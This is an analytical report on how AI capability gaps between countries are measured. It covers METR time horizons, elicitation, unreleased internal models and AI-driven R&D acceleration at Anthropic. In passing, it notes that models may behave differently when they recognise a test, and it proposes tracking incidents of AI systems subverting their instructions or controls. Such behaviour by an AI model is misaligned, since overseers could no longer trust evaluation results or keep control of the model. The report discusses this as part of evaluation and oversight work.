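Comparing the 27 hours directly with the earlier 12 would be a mistake. At that doubling time, nine months of progress should have multiplied the horizon almost sixfold, to nearly 70 hours. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, and some evidence supports the second explanation. When METR used only unpublished tasks and corrected for noise in the human times, it put Opus 4.6 at five hours and 20 minutes. Multiplying that by almost six gives about 30 hours, close to the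 27. This is a rough calculation from an uncertain correction, but it shows that changing the tasks can affect the estimate as much as many months of progress.

Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

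### How sound are the horizons?

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's earlier data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold. The curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line.

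This criticism mainly affects older models, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the range METR has tested, so a jump from 30 hours to 300 could be much easier or much harder than the chart suggests. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) had already shown that four statistical models fit METR's data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

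In late November, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's corrections for noise mostly lowered them, so even the direction of the overall error is unclear.

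Doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons themselves because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor cancels out. If METR's engineers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice too long, but the ratio between any two would be correct. A government could therefore put more trust in an estimate that its best model is two doublings, or about seven months, ahead of another country's than in a claim that the model can do 27 hours of work. The error does not cancel if it varies with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

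### When models have seen the questions

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall what it is supposed to work out. This can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous amounts of internet text. Suppose a model can work out 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a quarter of it. It gets that quarter right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 70%. On CAISI's scale, the memorised answers add 77 points, which is more than a month of progress at the frontier.

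Contamination is also hard to prove. About 15% of METR's early-2026 tasks were public, so METR recalculated models' time horizons without them. Most changed by only 5% to 10%, some upward, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, five public tasks in which models optimise machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

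METR thought this suspicious result probably had an innocent explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and Opus 4.6 was good at optimisation generally. METR suspected that the drop only showed how much a few tasks can change the result. From the scores alone, evaluators would have struggled to tell a contaminated model from one that was unusually good at five tasks. This would be even harder if the developer were in a rival country and did not answer their questions.

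### Why replacements are slow and costly

A harder test needs harder tasks, and measuring a time horizon requires timing people on them first. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. As Lee points out, many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000, so the essay's figure assumes much more expensive specialists. Either sum is small for a government, but the delay is harder to avoid, since a 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work even if the first attempt succeeds.

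Very long tasks may also stop measuring what they are meant to measure. Cotra notes that a typical one-hour task, such as finding one bug, is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project usually breaks into smaller pieces, much as a primary-school test with a hundred questions is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If most long projects are like that, a model that can reliably handle two weeks of work might make progress on projects of almost any length, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks splitting projects up probably won't fully work, because doing it well is itself difficult and requires an understanding of the whole project. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead.

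Much valuable work can't be graded automatically. In an ordinary workplace, goals change, tasks depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

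Developers' training methods make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well, so it works best when a computer can check the answers. Benchmarks are also easiest to build when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Models are therefore likely to saturate tests first in the subjects where tests are easiest to write. Two countries whose models look equal in those subjects could still be far apart in intelligence analysis or military planning.

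One alternative is to measure how much a model helps people. METR had been running a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, but its *Progress Report* (2026) says the trial became unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back work they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. Developers had also begun to run AI agents on several jobs at once, which made the time spent on each job harder to interpret.

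METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer design that avoids the first of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a machine-learning program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Running time has no maximum score, so this kind of test should saturate much later than a list of questions. An evaluator could also give one group the best American model and another the best Chinese one. However, the study is so far a pilot with a single task, and the result depends partly on how well the participants use AI.

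### What harder and private tests achieve

Keeping a test private makes its scores more trustworthy but doesn't seem to make the test last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that having public test data didn't affect how well a benchmark resisted saturation, but having experts select the material did. This makes sense if most benchmarks saturate because models really improve. A test is also harder to keep private when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because evaluators have to send the tasks there. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines.

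Harder tests bring success rates back toward the middle, where each task is most informative, but the rates rarely stay there for long. When Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, which is close to the middle but also well on the way to saturation. METR released its expanded set of 228 tasks at the end of January 2026, and its report for December to February already described the set as nearly saturated. Tasks of 160 hours would provide more room, but if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then about nine months from now the successor to a model with a 27-hour horizon will solve half of them.

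## How much of a model's ability does a test bring out?

A test can understate a model's ability even if it includes plenty of hard tasks. A model that solves a task can do it, unless it had memorised the answer or got lucky, but a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more computing. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on capability. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". The result depends on the model's instructions, the software around it, how much text it may work through, how many attempts it gets, and whether anyone trains it further for the task.

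### Instructions, tools and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug or search the web, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to tools, returns the results and keeps long tasks on track. ReAct, a very simple scaffold, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In METR's more elaborate Triframe, one copy of the model generates advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated one.

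*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, and the other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by only six. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault disrupted, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had slightly different tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the opposite was true on the harder questions, where the strongest model gained the most from planning.

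METR found much less difference in a test of its own. Sceptics had suggested that it was underrating models by using general scaffolds, such as ReAct and Triframe, rather than the developers' own coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The products may have shown no clear advantage partly because people normally use them interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user to consult. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering further help.

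Better instructions don't reliably help either. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the effect of each part of a scaffold separately. Improved tools raised the score by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, but changing the standing instructions alone lowered it by 2.3.

### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on a task to keep tests affordable. The cap often covers what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a long task can use millions of tokens.

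UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token cap can affect measured ability. The strongest models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI had earlier found, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. The recent trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the lower cap had made progress look slower.

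A low cap on the tokens an agent can use cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. In UK AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A time horizon measured under a low cap therefore depends partly on the cap.

The effect is uneven outside cyber. Many of these findings come from a UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which gave six American models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

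| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. Going from one million tokens to ten million raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Medicine is the clearest case of extra tokens making almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that they help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

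Newer models generally reached higher scores with large token budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A cap that barely affected 2024 models can therefore make a test substantially understate what newer models can do. Larger budgets aren't prohibitively expensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The total cost grows because reliable results require many tasks and several runs of each.

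### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, it has an even chance of solving the task at least once in 69 attempts. A tester who allows one attempt and a user who makes a hundred will therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

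In practice, a model's attempts at the same task aren't independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts on a test of 100 tasks. If each task has the same 10% chance, ten attempts per task should solve about 65 tasks. If instead the model always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the other 90, extra attempts add nothing. In METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task usually ended the same way, which suggests that software tasks are often closer to the second case.

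McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the shorter attempts, probably because hard problems need sustained work.

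These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they apply to a user who can recognise the right answer. Someone attacking a computer quickly learns whether the attack worked, but an intelligence analyst with ten conflicting assessments may have no way to pick the correct one. Feedback also helps the model during the task: on Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and nine when they were not.

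### Further training

Developers can also train a finished model further, for example to use a particular tool. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving models after their main training, including scaffolds and extra training, and estimated that most were worth at least as much as a fivefold increase in the computing used for the original training. Models were much weaker then, so the estimate is too old to apply to current ones, but many evaluations still leave out extra training. METR's comparison of scaffolds, for instance, used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version specialised for coding. The researcher who ran it doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but had not measured it.

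For open-weight models, this gap can grow after the test is over. Anyone, including a foreign military with private data, can download the model and train it further without publishing the result.

### The same set-up for every country?

An evaluator comparing countries can give every model the same set-up or look for the best one for each model. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave every model the same simple ReAct agent, with a limit per task of one million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and the cyber test, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. These limits are not directly comparable with UK AISI's, which use a different unit. CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 with the settings its developer recommends.

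Testing every model under the same limits makes it harder for an American agency to favour American models by working harder to bring out their abilities. But the limits probably lead the tests to understate what all the models can do. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token limits.

The shortfall will also differ between models. On Starace's harder questions, ReAct held Opus 4.7 back far more than it could have held back GPT-5.5. METR saw preliminary signs of the opposite pattern in older models, with Opus 4.5 doing better on ReAct and GPT-5 on Triframe. Neither comparison included a Chinese model, so they don't show whether CAISI's choice of scaffold helped or hurt DeepSeek. The token limits may have hidden part of the American lead, if stronger models make better use of large budgets.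 If DeepSeek trained its model to work with a particular scaffold, replacing that scaffold would make the lead look larger than it is.

These effects can be as large as the differences that governments care about. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If the tasks were equally hard, that would be about 210 points on CAISI's scale, or three and a half months of progress at the recent American pace. A gap that large between two countries' test set-ups could make an eight-month lead appear as short as four and a half months or as long as eleven and a half.

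A government wants to know what each country could do if it tried, and finding the best set-up for each model comes closer to measuring that. But the result then depends on how much work the evaluator puts into each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study of time horizons, and much less on the others. An American evaluator may also know American models better. Developers could supply their own set-ups, but they have a strong incentive to tune them to the test.

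The ranking of models seems to depend less on the scaffold than their scores do. Ndzomga, also cited by Starace, tried 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. An evaluator could check this by running each model on both the common scaffold and its developer's own. A change in the order would show that the comparison depended on the scaffold.

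### Published studies often test old models

CAISI at least tests recent models. Much academic research does not, so an official who relies on that research may underestimate what AI can do in medicine or law. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models. It used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when the tests took place. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, or about nine months at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

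Most papers do not say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. This smaller figure is better founded, but papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways. Under the assumed dates, the gap was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model a paper tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

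Many papers also leave out how they tested the model. Among papers with available full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21% said whether reasoning was switched on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. The audit does not show that newer models would have succeeded where older ones failed, since nobody reran the experiments. But a paper's finding that "AI cannot do this" may be based on an old model that had no tools and little time to work.

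### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The model proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. None of the tests described so far could have shown that the model was able to do this.

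According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 agents, which were copies of the model working at the same time and exchanging messages. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff gave groups different versions of the problem, with some asked to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in some 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff also passed useful ideas from each group to the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a version of the proof that a computer could check.

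The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That is 2,600 times the 50 million that UK AISI allowed for a single cyber task, a limit that also counted the text the model read. OpenAI executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million. Evaluators spend far less than that on a test question, but a government could easily afford it for something it badly wanted.

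OpenAI does not report a smaller run on the same problem, so the result doesn't show how much scale contributed. Staff also moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and guidance from staff may have mattered. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can reject a wrong proof. Ten thousand agents might be similarly useful for finding flaws in software, but less useful for judging what a foreign leader will do next.

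### Estimating what a test has missed

Evaluators can check whether a larger token budget would have changed the result. McFadyen and colleagues plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used and looked at the slope at the end of the curve. They treated a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten that UK AISI tested on narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million, so those scores are lower bounds. On HealthBench every curve had flattened, although a different scaffold might have raised the scores.

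METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. After the full test, it also checks whether the token budget was sufficient, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the comparison with Claude Code, METR raised Opus 4.5's budget from eight million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. METR's staff also read records of failed attempts and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. These checks cannot settle every doubt, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

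Governments are starting to agree on common methods. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, then published advice in July that covers elicitation.

UK AISI is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of a little over five points per doubling, so the same trend would give about 35% at 100 million. A forecast one doubling ahead is reasonable, but the Navier–Stokes run used 130 billion tokens, which is more than 11 doublings beyond 50 million, and nobody has shown that the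 trend continues that far.

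## How much do unreleased models change the picture?

Evaluators can test only the models they have access to. OpenAI had not released the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and every leading company has other unreleased models in training, in testing or in use by its own staff. A country's best model is usually one of these. Public comparisons therefore describe the frontier as it stood some time ago. The gap they show between two countries matches the gap between their best models only if each country's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones by about the same amount.

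A company's internal lead is how far ahead its best unreleased model is of its best released one. Like the capability lag between countries, it is easiest to express in months of progress.

### Why companies hold models back

Testing accounts for part of the delay. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company while staff check their safety, measure their abilities and refine them. Limited computing power can add to the delay, because serving a very large model to millions of people takes chips that the company may want for training the next one. Release also lets rivals study a model's answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation.

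A company may also want to keep a model for its own research. If the model speeds up AI development, selling it would speed up competitors too. Google's engineers, for example, have used an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data. Even when a model is on sale, staff may have a more useful version of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal versions that comply with any request and systems that can read private code or start training runs.

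An early public example came in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks later, but AI Frontiers reported that the olympiad model would stay unreleased for months. Tests of GPT-5 that August therefore did not measure OpenAI's best model for mathematics. Outsiders knew this only because OpenAI announced the result, and they could not judge from one result in one subject how far ahead the model was in general.

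Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a clearer case. On Anthropic's own capability index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, put the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months, or about six months ahead of the trend. The publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend, so Mythos Preview was up to about four months ahead of Opus 4.7.

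Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. It would not publish the details because it considered them too sensitive.

### Adding the internal leads

If both countries' internal leads were known, correcting a public comparison would be simple:

true gap = public gap + US internal lead − Chinese internal lead

Suppose the best released Chinese model is eight months behind the best released American one, as CAISI estimated in May 2026. If the United States has an unreleased model four months ahead of its best released one, the gap grows to 12 months. If China also has an unreleased model two months ahead of its best released one, the gap shrinks to 10 months.

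The table uses an American internal lead of two to six months and a Chinese one of zero to four. These ranges are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| US internal lead (assumed) | Chinese lead 0 months (assumed) | Chinese lead 2 months (assumed) | Chinese lead 4 months (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 months | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 months | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The true gap could be anywhere from six to 14 months, even if the public figure of eight is exactly right. The extremes require one country to hold back a lot and the other very little. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two leads are independent, there is a 75% chance that the true gap is between eight and 12 months.

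Uncertainty about internal leads makes it much harder to estimate the size of the gap than to tell which country is ahead. For China to be level with America, its internal lead would have to be eight months longer than America's. A government could therefore be fairly confident about who is ahead but have little idea whether they are ahead by half a year or more than a year.

Depending on what counts as released, an analyst could treat Mythos Preview as part of the American public frontier or as part of the internal lead, but counting it in both would exaggerate the gap. A country's internal lead runs from its best released model to its best unreleased one, and the two may belong to different companies. Longer American release delays might eventually widen the public gap as well as the internal lead, because a Chinese developer that relies on distillation cannot easily learn from an American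 model it cannot use.

### How long are the internal leads?

The evidence for any particular number is thin. AI Frontiers writes of "months" without measuring them, and Mythos Preview is one unusual model. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one outsider's expectation of how much each company's internal AI speeds up its engineering, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind well behind. Faster engineering does not convert directly into months of lead.

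There is a good argument that companies' unreleased models are only a short time ahead of their released ones. A model earns nothing from customers until it is released, and companies need revenue to pay for training the next one. A company that delays a release may also lose customers to a competitor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos Preview followed two months later. If a company releases each model before the next one is ready, its internal lead should rarely be longer than the time between releases.

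A company can release models often and still hold back its best one. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while the stronger Mythos Preview remained restricted. Competition gives a company a reason to sell a better model than its rivals do, but that model may not be its best.

Much less is public about unreleased Chinese models. The leading Chinese developers compete partly by publishing their models' weights, which suggests they don't hold models back for long. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only two weeks after announcing the model, but staff may have been using it for much longer. A chip shortage could lead a Chinese company to publish a model so that others can run it, or to keep the model private and save its chips for research. The government or the armed forces could also have versions trained on private data. The assumed maximum delay of four months is therefore at least as uncertain as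 the minimum of zero.

Theft could make estimates of a country's capability based on released models far too low. If a Chinese group stole the newest American internal model, the true gap would immediately disappear, while tests of released models would still show a gap of eight months. AI Frontiers points out that a country would have to steal a model before its release to reach the frontier this way. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers.

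### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's unreleased models. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

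*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR analysed Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own. But it did learn when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A government would need those dates, along with scores for released and unreleased models, to calculate an internal lead.

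Most of METR's team concluded from the data that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

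Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but that this reading doesn't hold once unreleased models are included.

The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look too steep.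 The benchmarks were also increasingly saturated. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experimental ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

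### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

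Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is reasonable, because a description of how a company sped up its research could help a rival do the same, in China or elsewhere. But the redactions also mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic had also planned a check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but dropped it before METR could reach a conclusion.

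Anthropic's public and private statements show how much a reader of published documents can miss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

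The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

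### Why acceleration could widen internal leads

A month's delay in releasing a model hides more progress when progress is faster. Suppose a company releases its models three months after staff start using them. If its pace of improvement doubles, a rival still improving at the old pace would need six months, rather than three, to get from the level of the released model to that of the unreleased one. The formula for the true gap treats all months as equal, so it would understate this increase.

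Acceleration also makes it more valuable to keep a model internal. Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on training compute and on software improvements that make better use of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If compute and software had contributed equally before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software had contributed two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

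Software improvements in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and combine as

software progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling or tripling software progress takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Further improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra's final guess was a speed-up of about ten times for each researcher. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The result depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for only a third, the required speed-up would be eight to 27 times, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

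Even a much smaller benefit would give a company a strong reason to keep its best model unreleased, so that it could help build its successor while competitors worked with weaker ones. The advantage depends on how much better the internal model is than the public ones, which competitors can use in their own research. Faster progress might also shorten the delay before release, because a company with a better model ready every few weeks gives up little by selling the previous one. Its internal models could then be fewer months ahead of its public ones but further ahead in capability.

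### Tracking how far AI has taken over research

If AI-assisted research drives internal leads, officials would want to know how much of it each company does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics. Some measure what AI could do, such as tests of research tasks and randomised comparisons of people and AI. Others record what actually happens inside a company:

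- how researchers spend their time, and how many of them there are
- how the company divides its compute between uses
- what share of research spending goes on capital rather than labour
- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what permissions it has
- how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, and how well human review catches errors

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers' work, or only that the company has bought more chips. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of compute use, capital share, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets but hide a single company pulling ahead. Outside researchers could estimate headcount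 and compute use from public sources, an approach that might also work for some Chinese companies.

Staff surveys are among the easiest metrics to collect, but they are also among the least reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Earlier, when Anthropic appeared to endorse a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up across all of an employee's work very unlikely.

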